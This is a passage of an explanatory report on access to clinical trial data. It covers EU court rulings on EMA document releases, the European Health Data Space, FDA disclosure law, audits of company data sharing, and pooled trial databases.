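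- Pari Pharma wanted to protect reports comparing its inhaled antibiotic with a Novartis product. The requester was Novartis, which was also challenging the approval of Pari's drug.

EMA was willing to black out some passages. The companies argued that this was not enough because a general presumption of confidentiality covered their reports. EU courts sometimes let an agency presume that a whole category of documents is confidential, so it can refuse a request without checking each page. The companies wanted that presumption to be mandatory for their reports.

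The General Court rejected the argument in February 2018. Röttger-Wirtz explains that the earlier cases accepting such a presumption all concerned ongoing procedures, whereas EMA had already finished assessing these drugs. PTC's approval was conditional, so the company still owed EMA more evidence, but the court held that this made no difference.

PTC and MSD appealed and lost again on 22 January 2020, this time for a simpler reason. The Court of Justice held that an agency may rely on a general presumption of confidentiality but doesn't have to, and can always examine the documents one by one, as EMA had done. *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020) notes that this was the court's first ruling on access to documents from applications to sell a medicine.

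This reasoning protects EMA's choice to release documents more clearly than it protects a requester's right to obtain them. If EMA itself tried to rely on a presumption to withhold them, a rival would need a different argument. *We Can Only Presume* (2021), a legal commentary on the rulings, says in its subtitle that they left the relationship between such presumptions and commercial interests "shrouded in mist".

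### What a company must now show

A company that wants to keep part of a report secret has to identify the passage and justify its request before EMA decides. It has to explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data, and how disclosure would be likely to cause concrete and reasonably foreseeable harm to its commercial interests. PTC lost partly because it had not given EMA these explanations in time, and courts judge EMA's decision only on the information the agency had when it decided.

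If a rival asks EMA for the study report on Maria's antidepressant and the maker objects that competitors could misuse the report, the maker will lose. The maker has a better chance if it points to two pages that describe a blood test it invented, shows that nobody else has published the method, and explains which product a rival could develop with it.

The General Court also rejected several broader arguments. PTC claimed that its report as a whole was worth more than the sum of its parts, even if many of the parts were already public. The court accepted that this was possible in principle but found PTC's claim too vague. MSD argued that its studies revealed its regulatory expertise. EMA replied that the tests followed official guidelines, and the court found no evidence of anything unique in them. The cost of the studies did not count either, since every drug company has to pay for such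 work.

The most important of these arguments was that a rival could use the reports to win approval for a competing drug. Regulatory data protection already guards against this within the EU, so the General Court saw no need for secrecy as well. Protection may be weaker elsewhere, as the industry had long feared of Brazil and China. The European trade association Eucope, supporting PTC, warned that companies that request reports can exploit them quickly inside and outside the EU, according to Brick Court Chambers. The court didn't rule this out, but held that PTC hadn't proved the risk, because EMA had withheld sensitive details such as the method for measuring the drug's concentration.

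Gerard Hogan, the Advocate General in both appeals, had advised the Court of Justice in 2019 to decide the other way, concluding that a general presumption of confidentiality should protect reports of this kind. Advocates General give the court an independent opinion before it rules, which the judges are free to ignore. *Third-party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency* (Stockebrandt, 2020) criticised the ruling for creating a disproportionate "duty of disclosure".

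Only the company knows which passages of its report matter, so it makes sense to ask it to identify them. This is a hard task, and the companies' objection has some merit. A company has to predict what a competitor might do with thousands of pages, and it cannot get a secret back if it predicts wrongly. But any presumption of confidentiality that kept PTC's report from its competitors would have kept it from everyone, because under the EU's access law EMA can't turn down a competitor and then give the same report to a doctor.

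The rulings concern reports, and no company has yet tested in the Court of Justice whether the same reasoning covers a full patient-level data set. EMA has rarely held such data sets in a usable form. If it starts to collect them routinely, a rival could request them under the same law, and EMA would have to consider patients' privacy as well as the commercial interests of the company that submitted the data. That company might have a stronger case for commercial confidentiality than PTC did, since a rival can sort the data by age or dose and find results that the report doesn't mention.

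### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2025, requires organisations that hold health data, including drug companies, to make them available for certain purposes. Most of these rules apply from 26 March 2029, but trial data are covered only from 26 March 2031.

The law covers data from trials under the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which took effect in 2022. It seems to leave out trials that ended under the older rules and trials run entirely outside the EU. If so, the law will do little for researchers who want the records of older drugs. Peter Doshi found the same gap in the industry's principles.

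Any person or organisation may apply, so a drug company has the same right to ask for data as a university. Applications go to a health data access body rather than to the company that ran the trial. Each member state has to set up such a body, which is a public authority that decides whether to issue a permit.

The permitted purposes include scientific research that contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of medicines. The law expressly says that such research includes developing new products and training and testing AI systems. It reserves some other purposes, such as official statistics and policymaking, for public bodies.

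The law bans the use of health data to:

- make decisions that harm people on the basis of their data, such as refusing them insurance or a job
- advertise or market products
- develop harmful products, such as illegal drugs, tobacco or weapons
- do anything that violates a country's ethical rules

The list does not include competing with the company that ran the trial. A rival could therefore apply for the trial records for Maria's antidepressant to design a better one for people over 50, but it couldn't use them to decide which doctors its sales staff should visit.

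### Trade secrets under Article 52

Article 52 of the regulation requires companies to make data available even when trade secrets, patents or regulatory data protection apply. The company must tell the authority which parts of the data need protection and why. The authority then decides what safeguards are necessary, such as making the permit depend on a contract between the company and the applicant. But if no safeguard can satisfactorily address a serious risk to the company's rights, the authority must refuse access to the data concerned. Either side can complain about the decision.

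As in the PTC case, the company has to be specific. But while EMA can only release a passage or black it out, the authority considers each applicant separately, so it can let a university see data that it withholds from a competitor.

While the law was under negotiation, EFPIA and other industry groups pressed for stronger protection of trade secrets and a larger role for companies in deciding what to protect. Under the resulting compromise, a company can argue that its data needs protection, but the authority decides. An official may not recognise what a competitor would find valuable, but a company that decides for itself has an incentive to call too much of its data sensitive. GSK's right on CSDR to refuse requests over "potential" competitive risk shows how broad such a rule can be.

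Permit holders must also work in a secure environment and can take out only results that don't identify anyone. This protects patients well but is less useful against rivals. A competitor that finds out an antidepressant hardly works in people over 50, for example, can profit from the discovery without copying any records.

The law also requires users to publish their results, normally within 18 months of finishing the work. Doctors, patients and the drug's maker would then learn about the problem too, which may deter companies that want to keep their findings private. How much protection companies have will depend on what the authorities in 27 countries regard as a "serious risk", and they could reach different answers about similar trials.

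### Why the FDA keeps its data

American drug companies routinely send the FDA electronic files of patient-level data, which its staff use to check the companies' analyses. The agency could therefore supply far more than the EMA if the law and its own policy allowed it.

A competitor can request the data under the Freedom of Information Act like anyone else, but the act's fourth exemption lets the government withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019, in a case about shops that accepted food stamps, the Supreme Court ruled that information can count as confidential if its owner keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner no longer has to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm.

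Two other laws make FDA staff cautious about disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information unless another law authorises it. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also forbids them to reveal trade-secret methods or processes.

The journalist Charles Seife tested the exemption when he sued for trial information on eteplirsen, Sarepta's drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York let the FDA withhold the information because disclosure would foreseeably harm Sarepta's commercial interests. Two years earlier, PTC had failed to stop EMA from releasing the report on Translarna, PTC's drug for the same disease.

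The US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act contains an exception that favours openness. It requires the FDA to release safety and effectiveness data on request once, for example, a drug's approval has been withdrawn or a generic version could be approved. The agency can refuse in "extraordinary circumstances". A rival can use this provision, but usually only after the data have lost much of their commercial value.

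Courts have also occasionally forced the FDA to release records faster. In January 2022 a federal judge in Texas ordered it to release 55,000 pages a month of its file on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, after the agency had proposed 500. The group of doctors and scientists that had requested the file put the documents online, where Pfizer's competitors could also read them.

### The case for reform

American law professors Christopher Morten and Amy Kapczynski argued in *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted*, a 2021 article in the *California Law Review*, that the FDA could share much more data without waiting for Congress. They proposed that the agency give independent researchers access to safety and effectiveness data on drugs and vaccines.

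Morten and Kapczynski base their argument on the difference between publishing data and sharing them under a contract. The Freedom of Information Act describes what the FDA may withhold, but it doesn't forbid the agency from sharing information in other ways. The Trade Secrets Act allows disclosures that the law authorises, and they argue that the FDA could provide this authority by issuing new regulations. Researchers would have to sign agreements that protect patients' privacy and rule out commercial use, so a rival company would not get the data.

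The main legal objection is that companies might call such sharing a seizure of their property. In a 1984 case involving the pesticide maker Monsanto, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets in safety data can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. Morten and Kapczynski reply that a company loses little if competitors can't use its data. New regulations would also warn companies not to expect complete secrecy for data they submit later. This answer is plausible for future trials but weaker for older files, which companies submitted when the FDA's rules promised more secrecy.

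The FDA has so far experimented with publishing study reports rather than patient-level data. In 2018 it invited companies to let it publish parts of these reports for up to nine newly approved drugs. Only Johnson & Johnson took part, with its prostate cancer drug Erleada, and the FDA ended the pilot in 2020.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of its "complete response letters", which tell companies why it can't yet approve their drugs. Two months later it released 89 more and promised to publish new ones soon after sending them. A rival can learn from these letters why another company's application failed, for example because a trial was too small or a factory failed an inspection. The FDA blacks out trade secrets and confidential commercial information before publishing the letters, and it doesn't publish the patient-level data behind its decisions.

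## How much data do researchers get, and what do they do with it?

A researcher who can't get patient-level data from a regulator has to ask the company that ran the trial. Nearly all of EFPIA's members say they share such data, but when outsiders asked for the data behind recent drug approvals, one team received them for about a sixth of the trials and another for about a third. Most people who get data use them to ask new questions. Very few check the original result, although campaigners argued for opening the data mainly so that results could be checked.

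### Listed, eligible and delivered

Suppose the maker of Maria's antidepressant has run ten trials of it. The company lists six on Vivli and tells a researcher who asks that she may also request a seventh. She requests all seven, and the company refuses two. Six trials are therefore listed, seven are eligible and five are delivered. Auditors have measured all three shares, and their percentages seem to contradict one another unless the reader keeps track of which share each one describes.

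Isabelle Boutron of Paris Descartes University and her colleagues looked for 966 randomised trials on CSDR, according to Medical Xpress' *Lack of voluntary data sharing from industry-funded clinical trials* (2016). The trials were of drugs from the four companies most active on the site. Eighteen months after the trials ended, the site listed 512 of them (53%). Companies tended to list their larger trials, so the listed ones had 74% of all the patients. GSK had listed 66% of its trials and Roche 33%. The share for the whole industry was presumably lower than 53%.

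### How many trials are eligible

Hopkins, Rowland and Sorich (2018), in *Data sharing from pharmaceutical industry sponsored clinical studies*, examined 61 industry trials whose results leading medical journals had published in the second half of 2015. Two years later, sponsors confirmed that researchers could request the data from nine of them (15%). They ruled out requests for 26, did not answer within three months about 22, and wanted a full research proposal before they would answer about the other four.

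Members of PhRMA or EFPIA had sponsored 30 of the 61 trials, including all nine that were eligible. Companies outside the two associations had made no promise in 2013 to share data, and almost none had a sharing policy.

*Audit of Data Sharing by Pharmaceutical Companies for Anticancer Medicines* (Modi, Abuhelwa and colleagues, 2022) covers the 115 cancer drugs that the FDA approved between January 2011 and June 2021. The drugs' labels summarise the results of 304 company trials, and researchers could request data from 136 of them (45%). Only 64 trials had public information on whether their data could be requested. For the other 240, the audit team had to write to the sponsor, and the median wait for a reply was 42 days.

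The newest of these audits, *The state of individual participant data sharing for the highest-revenue medicines* (Modi, Li and colleagues, 2025), covers the 30 drugs of any kind that earned the most in 2021. Of the 316 trials behind their American approvals, 201 (64%) were eligible for data sharing and 102 were not. Sponsors wanted to see a full proposal before deciding on the other 13.

The rise from 15% to 45% to 64% exaggerates the improvement, because the three samples differ. A fifth of the trials in the 2018 audit tested drugs or uses that neither the FDA nor the EMA had approved, and the later audits excluded such trials. But some of the improvement is real. None of the cancer trials in the 2018 sample was eligible, and the share of trials for which sponsors never replied fell from 36% to 3% by the 2022 audit.

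The same group at Flinders University in Australia carried out all three audits and also campaigns for more sharing. Its counts are fairly easy to check, since it published the raw data for the first two.

### The best-selling cancer drugs

In the 2022 audit, companies shared least where a rival would probably have wanted the data most. Researchers could request 35% of the trials of the ten best-selling cancer drugs, compared with 49% of the trials of other cancer drugs. For three of the ten, nivolumab, pembrolizumab and pomalidomide, the figure was below 10%. New results were also harder to get than old ones:

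| Time since the result went on the drug's label | Eligible trials |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 years | 29% |
| 3 to 7 years | 52% |
| More than 7 years | 74% |

Either commercial secrecy or a rule against sharing data from unfinished trials could explain this pattern. Companies keep testing a successful cancer drug on new groups of patients, so many of its trials are recent and still running. When Modi and colleagues asked sponsors why trials were closed to researchers, sponsors most often said they were still following the patients, a reason they gave for 89 of the 168 ineligible trials.

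Excluding those 89 trials nearly closes the gap. Among the remaining trials, 31 of the 52 on the ten best-selling drugs (60%) were eligible, as were 105 of the 163 on other drugs (64%). Sponsors were also withholding data from 21 finished trials until an embargo ended, 14 of them on best-selling drugs. If the embargoed trials are also excluded, the eligible share is higher for the best-sellers, at 82% compared with 67% for the other drugs.

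Timing therefore accounts for the difference between best-selling drugs and the rest. The companies could still have commercial motives, because they write the rules on timing themselves. In trials described as "still running", doctors were often only collecting further information, such as how long patients lived. According to the public register, 59 of the 89 trials had already finished collecting data on their main outcome. The FDA had accepted the results for inclusion on the drugs' labels.

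Companies have good reason to wait before sharing data, since early release could disturb the rest of a trial, but their rules differ. Roche makes researchers wait until at least 18 months after the last patient's last visit, according to *Autogene cevumeran with or without atezolizumab in advanced solid tumors* (2025). Lilly accepts requests six months after the United States and the EU have both approved the use and a journal has accepted the main paper, according to *Glycemia-based predictors of T2D development in adults with obesity and prediabetes* (2026). Under Lilly's rule, continuing to follow patients for ten years doesn't automatically delay access by ten years.

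Eligibility also varied by company. Amgen, AstraZeneca, Boehringer Ingelheim, Pfizer and Sanofi each made more than 75% of their cancer trials eligible, while five others made less than 10% eligible. One of those five was GSK, which had started the practice and had listed more of its trials on CSDR than the other companies in Boutron's study. A good record on older drugs evidently did not guarantee access to data on the newest ones.

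In the 2025 audit, researchers could request data from almost two-thirds of the trials of the 30 highest-earning drugs. This also counts against the explanation that companies withhold data mainly because a drug earns a lot. However, the audit had no comparison group of drugs that earned less, so it can't show whether high sales made any difference. Unfinished trials were much less likely to be eligible, as in 2022.

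### Asking for the data

In *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (2022), Siebert, Gaba and colleagues identified 292 main trials behind medicines that the EU approved after favourable EMA opinions from 2017 to 2019. They drew 62 at random and asked all 40 sponsors for patient-level data, which they received for ten trials (16%). Because the sample was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 8% and 28%.

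The median wait for those ten was 253 days, partly because the researchers' own legal department took a long time to approve the contracts.

Sponsors said 13 of the 52 missing trials were still running. They cited confidentiality for nine and privacy for only one. Companies with a public data-sharing policy sponsored 40 of the 52.

Some sponsors objected that the project lacked scientific merit, although a journal had already peer-reviewed the plan and agreed in advance to publish the study, and other sponsors released data for the same plan. In one case, Vivli told the team that Pfizer had bought the rights to a trial but didn't have the data, and referred the team to the original investigator, who no longer had any rights. After Vivli cleared this up, Pfizer refused access, citing a lack of scientific merit.

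*Heterogeneity and Utility of Pharmaceutical Company Sharing of Individual-Participant Data Packages* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2023) describes a more successful attempt. The researchers wanted to compare survival and side effects by race and sex in 91 trials of drugs for solid tumours. Within a year they had received data from 70 of the trials (77%), after a median of 123 days. They were more successful partly because they requested data only from trials that sponsors had already confirmed as eligible.

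Companies gave various reasons for withholding the other 21 trials. Four were part of ongoing dealings with regulators, and four involved drugs the company had sold or had developed with a partner. For 11 trials, the company disliked the proposed statistical analysis or thought the study would repeat what was already public. Platforms set up independent panels to make scientific judgements like these, but in all 11 cases the company decided by itself.

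| Audit | Trials | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Xpress on Boutron's study (2016) | 966 trials by four companies | Listed | 53% |
| Hopkins and colleagues (2018) | 61 trials from leading journals | Eligible | 15% |
| Modi and colleagues (2022) | 304 trials of new cancer drugs | Eligible | 45% |
| Modi and colleagues (2025) | 316 trials of the highest-earning drugs | Eligible | 64% |
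| Siebert and colleagues (2022) | 62 trials behind EU approvals | Delivered | 16% |
| Hopkins and colleagues (2023) | 91 cancer trials known to be eligible | Delivered | 77% |

The two delivery rates are closer than they look. The 91 cancer trials came from a list of 203, so the 70 whose data arrived are 34% of the full list. The trials behind the EU approvals were also newer on average, and more of their sponsors may have disliked the request because it was meant to check their results. In a survey that Siebert and colleagues cite, 97% of trialists were willing to share data for a study that pools several trials, but only 73% for a re-analysis.

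A promise of access doesn't always lead to data either. The same French group sampled another 62 trials, this time from those listed on Vivli, YODA and CSDR, and reported in 2022 that it had agreement for 90% of them. It withdrew its requests in early 2024 after re-analysing 21: all six from YODA, 15 of the 33 from Vivli and none of the 22 from CSDR. In *Inferential reproducibility of therapeutic research*, Naudet blamed slow peer review and delays in signing contracts, especially during the pandemic.

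### Old trials and academic trials

Researchers who wait for a trial to finish may still be unable to get its data, because companies lose track of old data. Hopkins and colleagues describe how another team tried to collect data from 108 trials of treatments for Alzheimer's disease and diabetes, with no limit on how old the trials could be. That team obtained data from 26 of the 78 industry trials. For 40 of the other 52, the data no longer existed or nobody could establish who owned them.

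The team got no data from the remaining 30 trials, which had public funding or no identifiable funder. Academics often fail to share data even after saying they will. *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) cites a check of 1,792 papers whose authors had offered their data on request. Only 7% supplied usable data. Drug companies withhold a great deal, but researchers may well have a better chance of getting data from them than from universities.

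### Gaps in the files

The 70 packages of cancer data varied widely in content. Some companies had deleted whole variables. Others had removed entries for some patients or replaced exact values with broad categories.

| What was missing or reduced | Packages affected, out of 70 |
|---|---|
| Age | 18 |
| Side effects | 12 |
| Weight | 10 |
| Race | 10 |
| Length of survival | 6 |
| Time until the cancer grew or came back | 6 |
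| Clinical study report | 20 |
| Explanation of how the company calculated its variables | 21 |
| Guide to what anonymisation had changed | 20 |

Each gap in the data prevents researchers from answering particular questions. Some companies removed rare side effects, which are the hardest to detect in a single trial and the ones researchers most need to pool across trials. Hopkins and colleagues judged that every data package could still contribute to some part of their project.

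Two companies provided data from every trial the team requested, with all the important variables intact. Both had asked an independent panel for its opinion on the proposal. Their example suggests that other companies removed more data than they needed to protect patients' privacy, though the risk of identifying someone varies from trial to trial.

Siebert and colleagues found similar gaps and had to ask for missing data in five of their ten trials. In two trials of the diabetes drug semaglutide, the sponsor had deleted patients' body weight to protect their identity, although weight loss was one of the trials' main outcomes. The sponsor also confirmed that anonymisation had made it impossible to reproduce its exact figures, even with its own code.

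### Years of delay

The longest delay usually comes before anyone can apply. *Availability and Use of Shared Data From Cardiometabolic Clinical Trials* (Vaduganathan, Nagarur and colleagues, 2018) examined 537 trials on CSDR of heart disease, diabetes and related conditions. The median trial appeared on the site 79 months, or more than six and a half years, after it ended. Many of these trials had ended long before the site existed, which inflates the figure, but the median was still 65 months for trials that companies added in 2016 and 2017.

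The application then takes several more months. Roche now tells researchers that approval on Vivli usually takes two to five months, according to *Werner helicase inhibitor for advanced microsatellite instability solid tumors* (2026). The research itself comes after that. Hopkins's team sent its requests in February 2022, and *Sex-based prognosis in industry-sponsored advanced solid tumor trials*, which pools data from nine companies and appears to result from those requests, came out in 2026.

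By then, doctors may have changed how they treat the disease. Delay matters less for research on questions that stay open for decades, such as how a disease progresses without treatment.

### Few researchers check the original result

By late 2019, researchers had published 88 papers and other outputs using data from CSDR, Vivli and YODA. Siebert and colleagues found that only three were re-analyses, which repeat a trial's own analysis to check the published result. Researchers also rarely request data for this purpose. In 2016, five of the 113 projects with signed agreements on three early platforms aimed to confirm a trial's main result, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Duke Clinical Research Institute Announces Study Published in JAMA* (2016). Vaduganathan and colleagues found one such proposal among the 30 they counted for heart and diabetes trials on CSDR.

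Researchers show just as little interest in checking results when no company is involved. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* (2026) cites a review of 172 requests to the data repository run by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a public funder. Two of the requests were for reproducing a result. Companies may still be deterring or refusing people who want to check their work.

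A more likely explanation is that researchers gain little from checking. Getting and understanding the data can take a year or more, and journals have little interest in papers that confirm earlier ones. Few sponsors or public bodies fund such work.

### Study 329, TORCH and SMART-AF

The most dramatic of the three published re-analyses, of Study 329, overturned the claim that paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents. The team worked under Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials, an initiative that invites outsiders to publish trials that sponsors have left unpublished or misreported.

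Study 329 was unusual because people already had good reasons to distrust it. The New York lawsuit over paroxetine was filed in 2004, and critics had published evidence of selective reporting in 2008, as Zarin and Tse note.

TORCH was a large GSK trial of an inhaler for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition common among smokers. Muff, Puhan and Held re-analysed it in 2018 to find out whether errors in counting outcomes had distorted the result. They concluded that the errors had probably made the treatment look more effective than it was, although random errors of this kind often have the opposite effect. They did not reverse the trial's conclusion, as the Study 329 team had done, but doctors choosing between inhalers also need to know how large the benefit is.

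The third re-analysis, of a heart trial called SMART-AF, came to much the same conclusion as the original.

Two out of three is an alarming rate of problems, but researchers don't choose trials to re-analyse at random. Vaduganathan and colleagues cite a review of 37 published re-analyses in which more than a third reached a different interpretation from the original. Random samples give a much more reassuring picture:

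- Siebert and colleagues reproduced the conclusions of all ten trials they received, covering 23 main outcomes. The statistician who did the work had not seen the published results.
- Naudet reported that 18 of the 21 trials in the unfinished follow-up were reproducible, and a second statistician had yet to check the other three.
- An earlier study of trials in two medical journals reproduced 14 of the 17 for which authors shared data, according to *The academic impact of Open Science* (2025).

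So repeating the calculations would probably reproduce most published trial results. But the samples were not fully random, because sponsors and authors chose which data to share, and a company that knew of an error could have withheld that trial's data. The checks also covered mainly the primary outcomes and started from the coded files, so they would not have revealed the miscoding in Study 329.

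An article can mislead even when its numbers are correct. One of the ten trials studied two doses of the antidepressant esketamine. Under its protocol, the researchers were not supposed to test the lower dose if the higher one failed. The higher dose failed, but the article still presented a favourable result for the lower one. Siebert and colleagues classed this as "spin", and a reader could have spotted it without patient-level data by comparing the article with the protocol.

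### What most researchers do instead

Most researchers want data for secondary analysis, which means answering a new question with them. Of the 113 projects in the 2016 count, 50 re-examined a treatment's effects, for example in particular groups of patients. Another 31 studied the disease itself or tried to predict who would respond to treatment. Other common uses are testing statistical methods and pooling several trials.

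One team, for example, used CSDR data to study how the risk of bleeding in the brain varied with blood pressure in people who had recently had a stroke. The sponsor had run the trial to test a treatment, but the trial's records of blood pressure and bleeding were also useful for this question.

Independent researchers are also well placed to compare or combine rival companies' drugs. According to ScienceAlert, Modi told the *Guardian* that companies won't share this kind of data with one another because they compete, so outsiders have to do the work. The nine companies whose cancer data went into the 2026 analysis by sex would have had trouble arranging it among themselves.

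It is harder to find out whether secondary analyses have improved treatment, because the audits count requests and publications rather than changes in what doctors prescribe. The early output was also small. Of the 30 heart and diabetes projects on CSDR, three had led to papers by May 2017. Two of those three papers each pooled many trials but used only one from CSDR.

### Low use and low value

By the end of 2015, researchers had requested about 15% of the trials on the early platforms, and the share was the same for heart and diabetes trials on CSDR in 2017. Critics of data sharing could reasonably ask whether the benefits justify the cost of preparing thousands of files.

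Many trials went unrequested partly because their data was never likely to interest anyone. More than a third of the heart and diabetes trials were phase 1 studies. Researchers had requested 25% of the phase 3 trials and 61% of the phase 4 trials, which test drugs already on the market. The US heart institute's repository held only 100 trials and some observational studies, but it had received over 800 requests by 2016. Demand there was highest for large, recent trials, and companies often make researchers wait years for data from trials like these.

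Lack of money and publicity also held down use. About two-thirds of the projects in the 2016 count had no direct funding. Eric Peterson, who directed the institute that did the count, blamed a "failure to get the word out". Low use therefore doesn't show that the data are worthless, but opening more files may achieve little unless somebody also funds research that uses them.

A count of re-analyses may also miss the main benefit of sharing data. A company that knows outsiders could examine its data has a reason to report its trials accurately. Tax inspectors examine only a small share of returns, but people fill in their returns more carefully because they might be checked. If data sharing deters misreporting in the same way, re-analyses could be rare and mostly uneventful because companies already report their trials accurately.

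But deterrence depends on a realistic chance of getting caught. A company can refuse a request, delay it for years or supply a file that no longer contains the evidence. The chance is lowest for new drugs, whose data matter most to patients and to the company's income. Siebert's team found no switched primary outcomes in its ten trials, as we would expect if deterrence worked. But other checks could also explain this result, because public registers make switched outcomes easy to spot and the FDA already re-analyses the data that companies send it. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare how accurately companies reported trials that outsiders could check with how accurately they reported trials that stayed closed, which none of the audits did.

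## Did outside pressure or maturing science open the data?

Outside pressure best explains why drug companies began offering patient-level data to independent researchers when they did. Science and cost explain why rival companies had already begun pooling records with one another. Those pools mostly contain control-arm data, which reveal little about a company's own product because they come from patients who received a placebo or an established treatment instead of the new drug.

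On the pressure explanation, companies gave way to the lawsuits, campaigns and regulators' plans of 2004 to 2014. On the science explanation, researchers learned to get more out of combined trials, new standards made it cheaper to combine them, and companies shared once the benefits exceeded the costs. Both explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different expectations:

| Question | If pressure opened the data | If science opened the data |
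|---|---|---|
| When did companies share? | Soon after lawsuits, rulings or threats of compulsory publication | Once methods and standards made it worthwhile, whether or not anybody complained |
| Which data opened first? | What critics wanted: full records on drugs in use, including patients who took the drug | What helps joint research most, especially on diseases where drugs keep failing |
| Which companies moved first? | Those with damaged reputations | Those working on the hardest diseases or with the best-organised data |
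| Who got access? | Independent researchers and the public | Anyone who could use the data well, including rivals |

### The scientific case

Researchers have pooled patient-level data since the 1980s. The Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group, based in Oxford, collected records on individual women from trials around the world. In 1988 it published an analysis of 61 trials with almost 29,000 women.

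Pooling helps most with questions that one trial is too small to answer. Suppose five companies have each tested a drug similar to Maria's antidepressant, and each trial included 60 people over 50. No single trial has enough older patients to show whether such drugs work at that age, but together the five have 300. Published averages would help only if every company had reported results for the same age group.

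Patient-level data also help researchers compare drugs that no trial has tested against each other. CSDR reports that Sarah Nevitt of the University of Liverpool used its data and data from other sources to make 45 pairwise comparisons of epilepsy drugs, and that her results are influencing treatment guidelines.

For years, pooling trial data was slow because companies arranged their files differently. One might record a patient's sex as M or F and another as 1 or 2, so somebody had to translate every column. CDISC, a nonprofit that sets data standards, developed a common structure for trial data more than 20 years ago. The FDA and Japan's drug regulator now require companies to submit data in CDISC formats, according to *Navigating data standards in public health*. A company that has prepared a file for the regulator has less work if it later shares the data.

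Shared rules for anonymisation and secure research environments reduced the risk to patients and spared each company from inventing its own system.

### Promises first, tools afterwards

Pooled analysis was about 25 years old when the industry promised to share data in 2013, so the method alone can't explain the timing. Better tools may explain part of it, though companies built several of the most important ones only after making the promise.

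TransCelerate BioPharma is a nonprofit through which large drug companies work together on how they run trials. In June 2014, eleven months after the industry's promise, TransCelerate (2014) announced a project to agree on how to anonymise patient-level data. In 2016, *Protecting patient privacy when sharing patient-level data from clinical trials* still described the industry's anonymisation standards as recent.

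CSDR, the largest platform of the time, also followed the promise. CSDR says it based its design on the July 2013 principles, and Novartis cited them as one of its main reasons for joining. The principles can only have shaped the joint site, because GSK's original site came before them.

Missing technology did not keep clinical study reports secret either. Anyone can read a report without a common data format, and EMA was already releasing reports in bulk by 2012.

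People who work on data sharing have tended to blame a lack of motivation more than technology. Project Data Sphere's *FDA* (2021) summarises the nonprofit's symposium with the FDA, where speakers agreed that "will, not technology" was the biggest barrier. Project Data Sphere exists to promote sharing, so it might be expected to reach that conclusion. *Opening clinical trial data*, by researchers who had tried the early company portals, gives a more mixed account. They found the industry "not yet highly motivated", but also thought common standards would have prevented many of their problems.

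Contracts caused delays that better software couldn't fix. *The Open Translational Science in Schizophrenia (OPTICS) project* (Wilcox, Savitz and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers combined data from schizophrenia trials run by Janssen, Johnson & Johnson's drug business, with publicly funded data. The paper's main practical advice was never to underestimate how long it takes to get access, especially to get universities to sign the data use agreements.

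The timing fits the pressure explanation less well after 2018. EMA suspended publication of reports that December, but Vivli, which had opened in July, kept adding companies and trials. This is weak evidence, because the suspension didn't affect patient-level data and companies still had a public promise to keep. But it suggests that companies didn't need a new scandal to keep sharing once they had hired staff and joined a platform.

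Pressure also can't easily explain why rival drug companies opened a joint database of Alzheimer's patients in June 2010, more than two years before GSK's promise.

### Four pools of data from rival companies

The Coalition Against Major Diseases, a group of drug companies, research foundations and patient organisations, created the Alzheimer's database. The Critical Path Institute, a nonprofit with FDA funding, ran the coalition. The coalition's *First Combined Pharma Trial Data on Brain Disease Made Widely Available* (2010) announced the release of records on more than 4,000 patients from 11 company trials. The companies were competitors, but they had repeatedly failed to develop new Alzheimer's drugs, according to AP's *Drug companies share data to speed brain research* (2010).

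The coalition wanted to model how the disease normally progresses. A company could then simulate a trial before paying for it, for example to decide how long the real one should last and when to test patients' memory.

By the end of November 2010, the database held nine trials from six companies, with 3,600 patients, according to Alzforum's *DC*. One trial each from Novartis and Pfizer had yet to arrive, which would account for the 11 in the announcement. Instead of waiting for the right technology, each company converted its own files to a data standard for Alzheimer's trials that the coalition and CDISC wrote as part of the project.

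The FDA and patient groups encouraged this work, but there is no sign that anyone threatened the companies. Six of them had expressed interest by late 2009, months before the European Ombudsman criticised EMA's secrecy.

Companies still withheld some data. Marc Cantillon, who directed the coalition, said they were "not always willing to give us datasets", and most of the data they shared came from older trials of drugs that treat symptoms. Scientists at the November meeting discussed what Eli Lilly might have learned from its rivals before it spent millions on semagacestat, an Alzheimer's drug that had just failed. Merck and Bristol-Myers Squibb had already dropped drugs that worked in a similar way. But Lilly would have needed the records of patients who took those drugs, and the database contained mainly placebo data.

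It has since grown to 12,811 patients from 36 trials, but Critical Path Institute's *Critical Path For Alzheimer’s Disease (CPAD) Database* still describes the treatment-arm data as "limited".

PRO-ACT pools data from trials on ALS, a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Prize4Life, an American ALS nonprofit, formed a consortium with a network of ALS researchers in 2011 and opened the database in December 2012. ALS is rare, and some patients die within a year while others live for more than ten, so a single trial gives a poor picture of its course. Several promising drugs had also failed in large trials.

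The organisers identified 27 trials from 1990 to 2010 with at least 80 patients each, and sponsors donated the data from 17. According to PharmaTimes, the company donors included Sanofi, Novartis, Teva and Regeneron. Outsiders did ask companies for data in this case, but they wanted help with a disease, not to check the companies' claims.

PRO-ACT is the main exception to the preference for control-arm data. *Using an onset-anchored Bayesian hierarchical model to improve predictions* reports that by December 2015 the database had 4,838 patients with at least one score on the standard ALS scale, of whom only 1,301 were on placebo. Most of the others had presumably taken a trial drug. Their records were less sensitive than they sound because most of the drugs had failed. The organisers also removed details of individual trials where they could, which made it harder for a rival to tell which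 drug a patient had taken. The database now covers 13,115 patients from 38 trials, according to the Neurological Clinical Research Institute's *Pooled Resource Open-Access ALS Clinical Trials Database*.

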